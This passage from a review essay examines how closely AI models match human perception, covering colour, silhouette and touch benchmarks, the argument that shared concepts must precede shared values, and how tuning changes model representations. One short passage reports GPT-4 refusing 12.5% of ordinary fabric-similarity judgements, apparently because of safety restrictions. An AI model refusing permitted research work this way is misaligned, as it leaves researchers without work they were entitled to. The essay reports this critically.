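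The models were CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures and score how well text fits an image. A model's answer was the square of colour that it scored as the best fit for the word. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it fell outside the region where 95% of people's answers should lie. They tested each person's answer against everyone else's in the same way, and people failed on 11% of answers about food and 20% of answers about popular culture.

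The models chose much the same colours as people for bananas, pumpkins and pigs. They generally matched people better on concrete things than on abstract or cultural ones, but with many exceptions in both directions. Their most frequent choice was the same as people's for Barbie (pink) and "ecology" (green), but it was blue for apples and toads.

The blue answers usually came from a single square near the middle of the board. Many models also chose one default colour for meaningless strings of letters, which suggests that they fell back on it when a word gave them little to go on. Falling back on a default is a different fault from making a wrong association, such as choosing pink for a ruby. It may also be partly due to the test, because models that learned from captioned photographs would rarely have seen a plain square of colour. A model that pairs "apple" with a blue square might still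 recognise a red apple in a photograph.

On some categories the models failed less often than people. One family, SigLIP, failed on 3% of answers about plants, compared with 13% for people. The models chose colours near the middle of the human range, while individuals sometimes chose colours further away. As with the word ratings, this doesn't make the models better than people at having human associations. A second test compared the centre of each model's five best-fitting colours with the centre of people's answers, and failure rates were often between 40% and 70%. This test is harder to interpret because five choices by one model aren't equivalent to answers from five people.

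Most of the participants were young Spanish speakers, and some of the words tested culture more than perception. Participants strongly associated tractors with yellow because of a popular Spanish song. A model that chose green could be right about what tractors look like and only lack the association from the song. The test measures something closer to shared memory and association than to how colours look.

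### Silhouettes and grouping

*More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi's comparison of 45 vision models, is the most direct test of whether accuracy brings a model closer to people. Thirty-four of the models were better than people at recognising silhouettes. Four of those were exceptions to the title because they also matched people's pattern of errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first among the four.

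For the other 30, the title is right on average but overstates the gap. Their median error consistency with people was 78% of the level between two people. The measure is noisy with only 80 silhouettes, so some of the 30 may really have been at the human level and some of the four slightly below it.

More accurate models tended to make more human-like errors, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.38) and had many exceptions. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared little of their error pattern. The original CLIP was only about as accurate as people, but its errors resembled a person's nearly as closely as another person's did. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the most human-like errors of the openly available models that answer in words, but it never reached human accuracy.

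Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three other tasks, all concerned with how people group what they see:

- In the colour task, a model saw three coloured marks and chose the odd one out. The researchers compared its choice with the one implied by 20 people's similarity ratings.
- The object task was the same with photographs of objects.
- In the counting task, a model had to say how many differently coloured groups of points were in a chart. People can usually keep track of somewhere between six and twelve.

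A model that did well on one task often did poorly on another. Correlations between the model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, was better at choosing the odd colour than the other models that only encode images, but it was middling on objects. The commercial models did better as a group than the smaller open ones, but they also varied widely. Models from one company could differ as much as models from different research traditions.

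People count the colours in a chart less accurately once there are too many, and none of the model families reproduced this pattern. An assistant that reads charts doesn't need to share this limit, but one that helps designers should be able to predict when readers will lose track of the colours.

### Questions that people find easy

In the grouping study, models were often more accurate than people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 2,876 questions about pictures that people answer easily and models often get wrong, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers included a question only if three people had answered it correctly, and they removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture.

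Eight models that accept both pictures and text had three tries at each question, and a question counted as solved if any of the three answers was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most questions, 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. The lowest score was 24.0%. Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5% of those about counting. No other model did better at counting, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7% of those questions.

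These figures overstate how reliable the models are, because a model needed only one correct answer in three attempts to solve a question. Each solved question had between one and three correct attempts, so Astra's average accuracy on a single attempt must have been between 9% and 27.5% for counting, and between 22% and 65.6% for the whole benchmark.

The selection of questions has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. After checking that people could answer the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that models had already mastered. Suppose they had started with 10,000 questions and models had mastered 8,000. A model that failed half of the remaining 2,000 would have failed only 10% of the original set. The real numbers may be quite different, but scores on any benchmark built this way show only that models still fail on some things people find easy, not how often they fail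 in general.

Three aspects of the test complicate comparisons between models. The researchers shrank the pictures for some models but not others, which could have hidden small details from those models. Reading text and interpreting structured images such as charts made up 70.9% of the questions, so the overall score mostly reflects those two skills. Another AI model judged whether the answers were correct.

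Nearly all these questions are about facts that don't depend on human experience, such as how many eggs are in a tray. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about qualities that people define by how they perceive them, such as how heavy a typeface looks or whether a colour scheme is garish.

### Differences between senses and tasks

Which senses a model matches people worst on depends on what the test asks. Scores from separate studies suggest that models match people well on colour, moderately on smell and hardly at all on touch, but these studies tested different models in different ways, so this order could be an accident. Studies that test the same model on several senses are better evidence, and they don't show that order. In Xu and colleagues' ratings, GPT-4's weakest sense relative to people was hearing, and touch was one of its best. Zhong and colleagues found very poor performance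 on touch when the task was to identify a fabric.

How closely models match people also varies within a single sense, as the four grouping tasks show for vision. A company that wants an assistant to choose fabrics would have to test it on fabrics, with questions like the ones its customers will ask. Good scores on colour, or even on other questions about touch, wouldn't be enough. An accuracy score can't replace that test either, because the most accurate models in the silhouette task weren't reliably the most humanlike.

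The touch and smell games show that researchers can measure a perceptual mismatch without mentioning goals, which supports the claim that the two problems are distinct by definition. These tests don't show that perception can fail independently of goals, because the text-embedding models in them don't choose actions or pursue anything like a customer's comfort. To show that, researchers would need to test an assistant that also has goals.

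A model's rules of conduct can lead it to refuse even a plain request for a judgement. Zhong and colleagues tried to use GPT-4 to assess how similar their participants' descriptions of touching cloth were, and it declined 12.5% of the tasks. They attribute the refusals to safety restrictions, because much online writing about touch is sexual. Scoring those refusals as wrong answers would mistake them for failures of perception.

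## The argument that shared perception comes before shared values

The touch, smell and colour tests compared judgements and left goals out. Some researchers connect the two by arguing that an AI has to understand the world as people do before it can share their values. Rane and colleagues set out the general case in *Concept Alignment*, the 2024 paper with the child who thinks the taller glass holds more juice. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already given the claim a mathematical form and tried it out in simulated mazes. The argument has three steps:

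1. What a person values in a situation depends on the concepts she uses to understand it.
2. An AI that represents the situation through different concepts will get her values wrong, or will have no way to express them.
3. So the AI's concepts have to match hers before its values can.

The argument's first step, that shared values require shared concepts, is easy to accept. The 2024 paper gives the example of two physicists who both talk about "motion". A follower of Aristotle uses the word to explain changes of quality, while a follower of Newton uses it to explain the flight of projectiles. They would find it hard to agree on which questions physics should pursue. The paper also points out that people disagree violently about values despite sharing most of their concepts, so shared concepts can't be enough for shared values.

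The second step is harder to establish because an AI's concepts could differ from a person's in many ways, some of which might not matter.

### Two kinds of wool under one label

In the clearest case, the AI can't tell two things apart at all. Suppose a wearer likes soft wool, which she values at +1, and dislikes coarse wool, which she values at −1. The assistant's internal code has a single label, "wool", for both. Its goal is a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as possible, and it has to calculate that number from its code. If f(x) is the label for garment x and R is the reward, then:

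f(soft) = f(coarse) = "wool", so R(f(soft)) = R(f(coarse)) = R("wool")

This is true whatever R is. If the shop sets R("wool") to +1, the assistant overvalues coarse wool by 2. If the shop sets it to −1, the assistant undervalues soft wool by 2. If the shop sets it to 0, the assistant overvalues coarse wool by 1 and undervalues soft wool by 1.

The error also affects choices between wool and other fabrics. Suppose the wearer values cotton at 0.2, so she ranks soft wool first, cotton second and coarse wool last. If R("wool") is above 0.2, the assistant will offer her coarse wool over cotton. If it is below 0.2, the assistant will offer her cotton over soft wool. Collecting more of her ratings doesn't help. If 80% of the wool she tries is soft, her ratings of "wool" will average 0.6, and the assistant will become increasingly certain that she prefers coarse wool to cotton.

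This supports the strong version of the claim that perception comes first, in which an AI can't even have the right goal until it judges things as people do. An assistant with this code can't have the wearer's goal, because no reward it could calculate would rank the garments as she does.

However, to avoid the problem, the code only has to distinguish between things that she values differently. It doesn't have to arrange fabrics as people do. An assistant that recorded only the average fibre width of each sweater would represent knitwear very differently from how people perceive it, but a reward defined on fibre width could still rank fine, soft wool above coarse wool. The example therefore shows that an AI needs to preserve certain distinctions, which requires less than sharing human perception.

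Whether perception has to come first also depends on why the two wools have the same label. If feedback can't change the code, the argument applies in full, and the shop has to replace the code before feedback about values can work.

If training can change the code, training on the wearer's ratings may split the label. When she keeps giving opposite scores to garments that the assistant treats as identical, the assistant can reduce its error by finding a feature that separates them. Its perception and its goal would then improve together from the same data, so neither would have to come first. Codes can be changed in principle, since researchers have retrained vision models to make their similarities more like people's.

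The third possibility is that the input lacks the information. If the catalogue describes both sweaters only as "100% wool", no code and no training can separate them. A person shopping from the same catalogue couldn't tell them apart either. The assistant needs a measurement of the fibre or a report from someone who has worn the sweater. The descriptions in the touch experiment were close to this case, because the entries for the two wools shared three sentences.

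### Inferring goals from behaviour

In the wool example, the AI's own code is at fault. The 2023 paper by Rane and colleagues deals mainly with an AI that sees a situation correctly but misunderstands how a person sees it.

The setting for this argument is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone behave and works out what reward she is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the system works out how to behave. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* that researchers use the inverse method because a suitable reward is difficult to write down for real tasks. Inferring a reward is also more useful than copying behaviour in new situations. A system that infers from someone's meals at home that he dislikes spinach can predict what he will avoid in a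 restaurant.

The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer begins with some idea of how likely each reward is, then favours the rewards that would make the observed behaviour likely. To do this, it has to assume how a person with a given reward would behave. It usually assumes that she plans well, or nearly so, using an accurate picture of how the world works.

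People often plan using a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that leaves out details to save attention. Which details they leave out can depend on their goal. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. She may not have noticed the lane. An observer that assumes she has noticed it will look for a goal that explains why she is standing there, and might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

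Their solution is to infer the reward and the construal together:

P(reward, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

The observer can now explain an odd choice in two ways. The person may want something unusual, or she may want something ordinary but not fully understand how to get it.

### Alice and the bakery

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. A bakery sells delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, while a fast-food restaurant sells decent coffee at too high a price and makes her queue. She would always choose the bakery if she thought she could get to it. But it is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through another building. Alice doesn't know that this building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer that knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude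 that she prefers fast food.

Some invented figures show how joint inference avoids the mistake. Suppose the observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first two, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, in another part of town, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. Assume that someone who thinks she can reach both places chooses her favourite 95% of the time, while someone who thinks she can reach only one always goes to that one. The table shows how likely each combination of preference and knowledge makes the three trips:

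| Prefers | Knows about the unlocked building | Trip 1: fast food | Trip 2: fast food | Trip 3: bakery | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Bakery | No | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An observer that assumes Alice knows about the building uses only the first two rows. If it starts with no opinion about her preference, it ends up giving a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery. An observer that uses all four rows, and starts by considering them equally likely, gives a 91% chance.

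The second observer needs the third trip. After only the first two, it would have put the chance at 35%, because someone who thinks the courtyard is closed will go to the fast-food restaurant whatever she prefers. An observer that considers construals avoids being confidently wrong, but it can learn what Alice wants only by seeing her choose between places she thinks she can reach.

The method also risks explaining away choices that Alice fully intended, because an observer that considers any construal could treat any choice as a mistake. Someone has to decide which misunderstandings are plausible. In the experiments, the researchers did this by giving the observer just two construals, and they acknowledge that such a simple model would be insufficient in the real world.

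### Mazes and people

The experiments replaced the city with mazes. In each maze, blocks of nine squares stood for buildings. Walkers could not enter the dark blue squares but could pass through the light blue ones, called notches. Each simulated walker started at a circle and headed for a pink goal or a yellow one. Some walkers used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. The two preferences and two construals gave four types of walker, and the researchers recorded each type in three mazes.

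When a walker used the notches, an observer that inferred only the reward did about as well as one that inferred the reward and construal together. The two observers differed on the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The reward-only observer confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

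Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. For each walker, the participants said whether it was true that the walker had realised she could use the notches, and whether it was true that she preferred pink to yellow. These are the percentages who got her preference right:

| Walker | Correct about her preference |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
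| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so most people could make the inference that the reward-only observer got wrong. But the instructions had warned them that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach to her. The study shows that people can allow for a construal when someone has pointed out the possibility. It is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. Even with the warning, 30% were wrong about the hardest walker.

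People's judgements about preferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint observer's conclusions and 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. Each correlation is based on four data points, one for each type of walker, so the comparison adds little to the fact that only one observer got the hardest case right.

### How large the loss can be

The paper uses a result from Viano and colleagues to put a limit on how badly an observer can do if it ignores construals:

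loss ≤ γ × R<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The loss is how much less total reward a system gets when it learns its goal with the wrong model of how the person plans instead of the right one. The discount, γ, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later, and R<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest reward available in one step.

The mismatch measures how far apart the two pictures are. It is calculated by adding up, for each situation and action, the differences between the probabilities the pictures give each outcome, and then taking the largest total. Suppose a door always opens in one picture and opens 95% of the time in the other. The probabilities differ by 0.05 for the door opening and by 0.05 for it staying shut, so the mismatch is 0.1.

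With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no plan can be worth more than 10 or less than −10. A small misunderstanding about a door could apparently remove nearly all the reward that the best plan could earn.

But 9 is the most the formula allows, and the actual loss can be much smaller, as in an example from Viano and colleagues. An expert has two actions. The first is meant to lead to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, and the second leads to a bad state, worth −1 at every later step. The expert always chooses the first action, but in her environment it fails 5% of the time and puts her in the bad state. In the learner's environment, the first action always works. The learner treats the expert's failures as intended and tries to end up in each state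 as often as she did, so it chooses the second action 5% of the time.

With the same discount as before, this learner earns 8.1 out of a possible 9. The loss of 0.9 is a tenth of the formula's limit. Both papers describe that limit as tight, but this example, which Viano and colleagues offer in support, falls far below it at this discount.

For the mazes, the formula gives no information. In one picture, a walker who steps into a notch is certain to move, while in the other she is certain to stay where she is, so the mismatch is 2, the highest possible value. With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit would be 180, but two plans can never differ by more than 20. The mazes are better evidence than the formula that ignoring construals can lead to serious mistakes.

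Viano and colleagues also found a way to reduce the loss without working out how the expert's environment differs. They trained the learner with an opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes over 5% of the time accounts for all the bad outcomes, so the learner always chooses the good action itself and loses nothing. The method requires only a rough estimate of how large the mismatch is. In simulated grids, it did better than the standard method as the mismatch grew, and sometimes slightly worse when there was little mismatch. If a learner can hedge against a difference that hasn't been identified, it doesn't always have to remove that difference before learning someone's goal.

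### Misreading a person and perceiving differently

In the maze experiments, both AI observers perceived the maze accurately, including its notches, and only the walker's picture of it was incomplete. The joint observer succeeded because it modelled her picture while keeping its own.

The assistant in the sweater example misjudges the wool itself, whereas one that misreads a construal may know exactly how the wool feels but fail to realise that the customer doesn't. Suppose she keeps ordering coarse wool online because the photographs make it look soft. An assistant that assumes she knows what she is buying will conclude that she likes scratchy sweaters. Learning more about how wool feels wouldn't correct that conclusion, but learning what she could tell from the photographs would.

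Sharing a person's view of a situation can even be a disadvantage. An AI that also thought the courtyard was closed would not mistake Alice's visits to the fast-food restaurant for a preference, and it would learn what she liked once it saw her choose a bakery on the street. But it could not tell her that she can reach the bakery in the courtyard through the unlocked building. To be useful to her, it has to know about that route and realize that she has missed it.

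The maze results are therefore good evidence that an AI learning people's goals by watching them has to model how those people see their options. The results don't show that the AI has to see the options the same way itself, and they concern only one way of learning goals. If Alice said that she preferred the bakery, the observer could learn this without knowing anything about how she pictured the courtyard, provided that they both meant the same thing by "bakery".

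### How one penalty spreads

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested something closer to the original claim by varying how human-like an AI's representations were and measuring how well it learned human values. Two of the three also worked on the maze paper, so much of the evidence for the prerequisite argument comes from the same small group of researchers.

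The argument starts with a hypothetical robot assistant that learns a person's values from her feedback. When the robot steals some candy, she penalises it. She doesn't want to have to penalise every other kind of theft separately, so the robot should also become less willing to do things she would regard as similar.

The simplest case involves one act that has received feedback and one that is new. If the learner starts by expecting every act to be worth 0, and counts an act's similarity to itself as 1, its prediction is:

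predicted value of the new act = similarity to the old act × feedback on the old act

Suppose two learners each received a penalty of −1 for stealing candy and must now predict the value of stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. The learner that gives the two acts a similarity of 0.9 predicts −0.9, and the one that gives them a similarity of 0.2 predicts −0.2. If the only alternative is an act that both value at −0.5, the first learner will choose the alternative and the second will steal the quarter. Both received the same feedback and have the same goal, which is to choose the act with the highest value.

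Seeing too much similarity between acts also causes problems. A learner that compared acts by the words in their descriptions might treat buying candy as very similar to stealing candy and refuse to do either.

With two old acts, the learner also has to judge how similar they are to each other. In a simple case from the paper, the prediction becomes:

predicted value = s × (feedback 1 + feedback 2) / (1 + t)

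Here s is the new act's similarity to each of the old acts, and t is the similarity between the two old acts. If both old acts received −1, s is 0.6 and t is 0.5, the prediction is −0.8. A learner that underestimates s by 0.3 predicts −0.4, an error of 0.4, while one that underestimates t by 0.3 predicts −1.0, an error of 0.2. The paper concludes that, in general, misjudging how new acts relate to old ones does more damage than misjudging how the old ones relate to one another.

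### Fifty acts

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote descriptions of 50 acts, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Twenty people rated the morality of each act from 0 to 100. Other participants rated how similar the acts were, and each of the 1,225 possible pairs received more than 20 ratings.

The researchers then collected similarity judgements about the same acts from 20 language models. Sixteen were text-embedding models, like those in the touch and smell games, and for these they measured the distances between the models' codes for the acts. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate the similarity. The rank correlation between a model's judgements and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the models matched people very closely.

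A simple learning program used each model's similarities to learn the morality ratings. In each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of 10 acts and received feedback based on that act's rating. All the acts offered in this phase came from the same 25 of the 50. The program then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The researchers counted a choice as harmful if people had rated the act below 50.

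The table shows how the program's results correlated with how human-like its similarities were:

| Phase | Average rating of chosen acts | Number of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with 25 acts | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| New acts, no further learning | 0.63 | −0.69 |

Programs with more human-like similarities chose better acts in both phases and made far fewer harmful choices among the new acts, but they made slightly more harmful choices during learning. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra choices were acts people had rated just below 50, and that the programs chose very bad acts much less often. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the number of harmful choices alone doesn't support their claim that human-like representations make learning morality safer.

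The experiment also supported the prediction about new and old acts. When the researchers measured human-likeness using only pairs that linked one of the first 25 acts to one of the other 25, the correlation with the average rating of new acts rose from 0.63 to 0.77. When they used only pairs within the first 25, the correlation fell to 0.50.

They repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and compassion. For eight of the nine, more human-like similarities were again associated with better choices among new acts. The exception was the difficulty of an act, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual for a shared human representation to help. Harmful or otherwise low-rated choices during learning became slightly more common for compassion, integrity and loyalty, as they had for morality.

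Two further tests make it less likely that the correlation across 20 models has some other cause, such as models with more human-like similarities simply being better models.

In the first, the researchers gradually blended each text-embedding model's similarities with people's. Performance improved as the human share increased. The blending resembles the first half of the shop's test because it corrects how the program represents the acts without changing its goal or feedback.

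In the second, they compared a program that used people's own similarity ratings with one that judged two acts to be similar if their descriptions had about the same number of letters. When learning about morality, the program using human ratings made about 38 harmful choices in 1,000 turns, and the length-based program made 594. With new acts, the figures were 18 and 438. The length-based program was better at learning a reward that depended only on the length of the description, so human similarities were not better for every purpose. In separate simulations, programs whose similarity judgments fell below a certain level of human-likeness did worse than a standard method that used no similarities and learned about each act separately.

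### What the frozen learner can show

These experiments are the best evidence that an AI's representations affect how it learns values, but they don't show that human-like representations are necessary for learning them. Wynn and colleagues don't claim this either. They call such representations "helpful (although not sufficient)".

The program's similarities were also fixed by design, so it could learn what an act was worth but not revise which acts it treated as alike. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the representation, but it means that the results apply most directly to systems with fixed representations. A program might recover from a bad start if it could learn from a penalty for stealing not to group acts by the length of their descriptions.

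Unlike the assistant with one label for all wool, even a frozen program with poor similarities can eventually learn what each act is worth by trying them all and receiving feedback, as long as it doesn't treat any two acts as identical. But it will do more harm while it learns and will be a poor guide to acts it hasn't tried. Those are serious faults in a system that makes recommendations to people. Shared representation therefore helps a system learn values faster and more safely, but the system can learn them without it.

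One of the paper's additional results fits poorly with the strong version of the claim. The researchers gave the morality task to nine large language models, which saw the available acts and earlier rewards as text and replied with a choice. The worst model made an average of 2.9 immoral choices, and most made fewer than one. Three GPT-4 models behaved almost perfectly, even though their similarity ratings had correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.40. Wynn and colleagues attribute the high scores to the models' extensive training on human preferences, and say that the task may have been too easy for them. More human-like models still did slightly better, but the correlation between human-likeness and average reward was only 0.1.

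It is also unclear how much the experiment has to do with perception. The learners never saw or felt anything, and the acts were short descriptions of moral situations. When people judge whether stealing a quarter is similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver, they may well be thinking partly about how wrong the acts are. If so, the human similarity ratings already contained some of the values the program was meant to learn, and it would be no surprise that they helped. This is only a possibility, because the question people were asked didn't mention morality. A test with fabrics would avoid this problem, because people can judge how similar two sweaters feel without deciding which they prefer. The program would learn a wearer's preferences from a few garments, using similarities from either people's ratings of how the garments feel or a text model, and then choose among garments she hadn't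 tried.

### What "first" means

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, the 2026 paper that places value alignment on top of state-representation alignment, distinguishes two kinds of priority. Values can come first in deciding what is worth noticing or protecting, but representations come first in practice because people can't compare or dispute a value judgement until they have some grasp of what it is about. The paper calls this an operational order and says it does not make representation more important than values.

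Under the paper's standard, each side must also be able to process what the other means, even if some meaning is lost, but their representations need not be identical. In one example, a machine-learning engineer and a clinical psychologist both want to improve people's long-term well-being. The engineer thinks of well-being in terms of behavioural data, and the psychologist in terms of trust and responsibility. Their values partly agree although their representations differ, so shared values can't require fully shared representations. But the two do need to understand each other well enough to find out that they agree.

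The paper accepts that current methods such as preference training can work without special effort on perception if the people and the AI already understand the situation in compatible ways, but it objects to using them where that understanding is missing. In the wool example, ratings of sweaters would mislead an assistant unless it could already tell soft wool from coarse, in which case they would be useful.

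The argument is conceptual, but researchers could test its claim about order. They could train two copies of the same assistant on the same wearers' reports of how fabrics feel and the same customers' choices. One copy would learn from the reports first and the other from the choices first. If perception has to come first, the copy that started with the reports should end up making better choices, and further training should not close the gap. Neither the maze study nor the experiment with 50 acts compared the two orders.

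## Whether training for goals and instructions also corrects perception

Developers train language models to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. If perception has to be corrected separately, this training should leave most of a model's mismatch with human perception in place, and training on data about human perception should reduce it. Researchers have mostly tested the first prediction on language models and the second on vision models.

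### What each kind of training changes

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In instruction tuning, they train it further on examples of requests and good responses. In preference training, people, or sometimes another AI model, compare responses to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

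Each method changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has no separate set of weights for its goals, so preference training can also change how it represents wool, but only if the change leads to responses people prefer. If every comparison is about politeness or computer code, the training probably won't change how the model represents wool.

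Perceptual tuning uses people's judgements of how things look, sound or feel. A developer might ask people which two of three fabrics feel most alike, then adjust the model until its representations of those two are the closest pair.

### Before and after tuning

Several comparisons suggest that instruction tuning brings models closer to people. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) compared models' internal representations with three sets of recordings of human brain activity, and found that instruction tuning improved the match by an average of 6.2%. When the researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on the same examples with the instructions removed, the match improved by less. Some of the benefit therefore came from the extra text and some from learning to follow instructions. The recordings show how the brain responds to language rather than to sensations such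 as the feel of wool.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that, of the model features it examined, instruction tuning best predicted whether a model represents concepts as people do. In a few models with published versions from intermediate stages of training, instruction tuning and a form of preference training both improved the match, while training on problems with checkable answers had less effect. The researchers caution that there were too few versions for a systematic analysis. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which tested how models judge similarities between words, instruction tuning helped some models and did no significant harm to any.

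*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models gave more probability to the responses people actually made than their tuned versions did, in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. In the Qwen family, though, the gap grew with each generation.

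These results can fit together, because a model can get better at giving the typical answer while getting worse at predicting how answers vary. Suppose 70% of people pick silk as the odd one out and 30% pick cotton. Here are invented probabilities for a model before and after tuning, with the average penalty for each. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's answer, so lower is better:

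| Model | Silk | Cotton | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 40% | 0.63 |
| After tuning | 95% | 5% | 0.93 |

Both versions favour the majority's answer, but the tuned one does worse because it nearly rules out the answer that 30% of people gave. This may not be the whole explanation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* points out that if tuning only made models more decisive, they should still pick the right answer at least as often as before.

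Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured variety directly. They asked small open models for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each model played 150 participants, and each participant answered twice. The researchers then calculated:

diversity = average of |difference within a participant − difference between participants| / √2

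The score is near zero when everyone has the same loose associations, because two answers from one person then differ about as much as answers from two people. It rises when individuals are consistent but differ from one another. People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference training reduced the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, a small change compared with the human score.

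A second test asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and her co-authors estimated the probability that respondents had more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training reduced the probability for models by 0.079 on average, although one pair of models based on Google's Gemma did not follow the pattern.

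Only one of the study's five model pairs tested the effect of human preferences, and the researchers dropped that pair's untuned model from both tests because it gave too many invalid answers. The remaining pairs therefore show the effect of preferences supplied by another AI model, and training on people's own choices might have a different effect.

Together, these studies suggest that training for goals and instructions also changes a model's concepts. They provide much less evidence about the senses, because even the colour test, which comes closest, measures associations with words. No published experiment appears to have given one copy of a model ordinary preference training and another copy sensory data, then compared their judgements of how things feel, smell or taste.

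### Retraining vision models on human judgements

Google DeepMind has tried to align vision models with human perception directly. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

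The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. These answers covered photographs of only 1,854 objects. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful models trained directly on so few pictures immediately overfit, meaning that they learn the particular pictures too closely, and they forget many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoided this in three steps:

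1. They made a "teacher" by freezing an existing vision model and training a small add-on that transforms its representations. They trained the add-on to match how divided people were likely to be over each set of three pictures, as well as which answer they favoured.
2. They used the teacher to generate judgements about 10 million new sets of three, drawn from more than a million photographs. Each set had two pictures from one group of similar images and one from another.
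3. They retrained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The students learned from probabilities. If S<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the representations of pictures i and j, the probability that these are the closest pair is:

P(i and j) = exp(S<sub>ij</sub>/τ) / [exp(S<sub>ij</sub>/τ) + exp(S<sub>ik</sub>/τ) + exp(S<sub>jk</sub>/τ)]

Here τ controls how strongly the model favours the closest pair. Suppose τ is 1, and the teacher gives the fox and cat a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs 0. The teacher then assigns a 79% probability to the starfish being the odd one out. A student that gives the fox and starfish a similarity of 1, and the other two pairs 0, assigns that outcome a probability of only 21%. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

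The researchers tested the students on a new set of odd-one-out questions. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others:

| Type of question | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
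| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Retraining helped most where the original models had done worst. Models that were already good gained little, and DINOv1 scored 62.92% on differences within a category both before and after retraining. As with the word ratings, a model can beat the human figure just by giving typical answers. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) interprets the high scores this way.

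The students also became uncertain about more of the questions that people found hard. On questions about broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Retraining also made the students better at recognising categories from one labelled example per category, in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that vision models often misclassify. Making a model more human-like therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate.

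Two Gemini models from 2025 did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly better, but fell well short of the students. Like other chatbots, Gemini had been trained to follow instructions and satisfy users, so this result fits the idea that such training doesn't fully correct perception. It is weak evidence, because Gemini and the students differed in many other ways.

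The results are good evidence that data about human judgements can change a model's representations in ways that carry over to new pictures. However, the judgements concern what objects are as well as how they look. Someone may pick the starfish as the odd one out because foxes and cats are both furry, or because both are mammals. The results are therefore partly about concept alignment, and they don't show that the same method would work for itchiness.

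### Which judgements help

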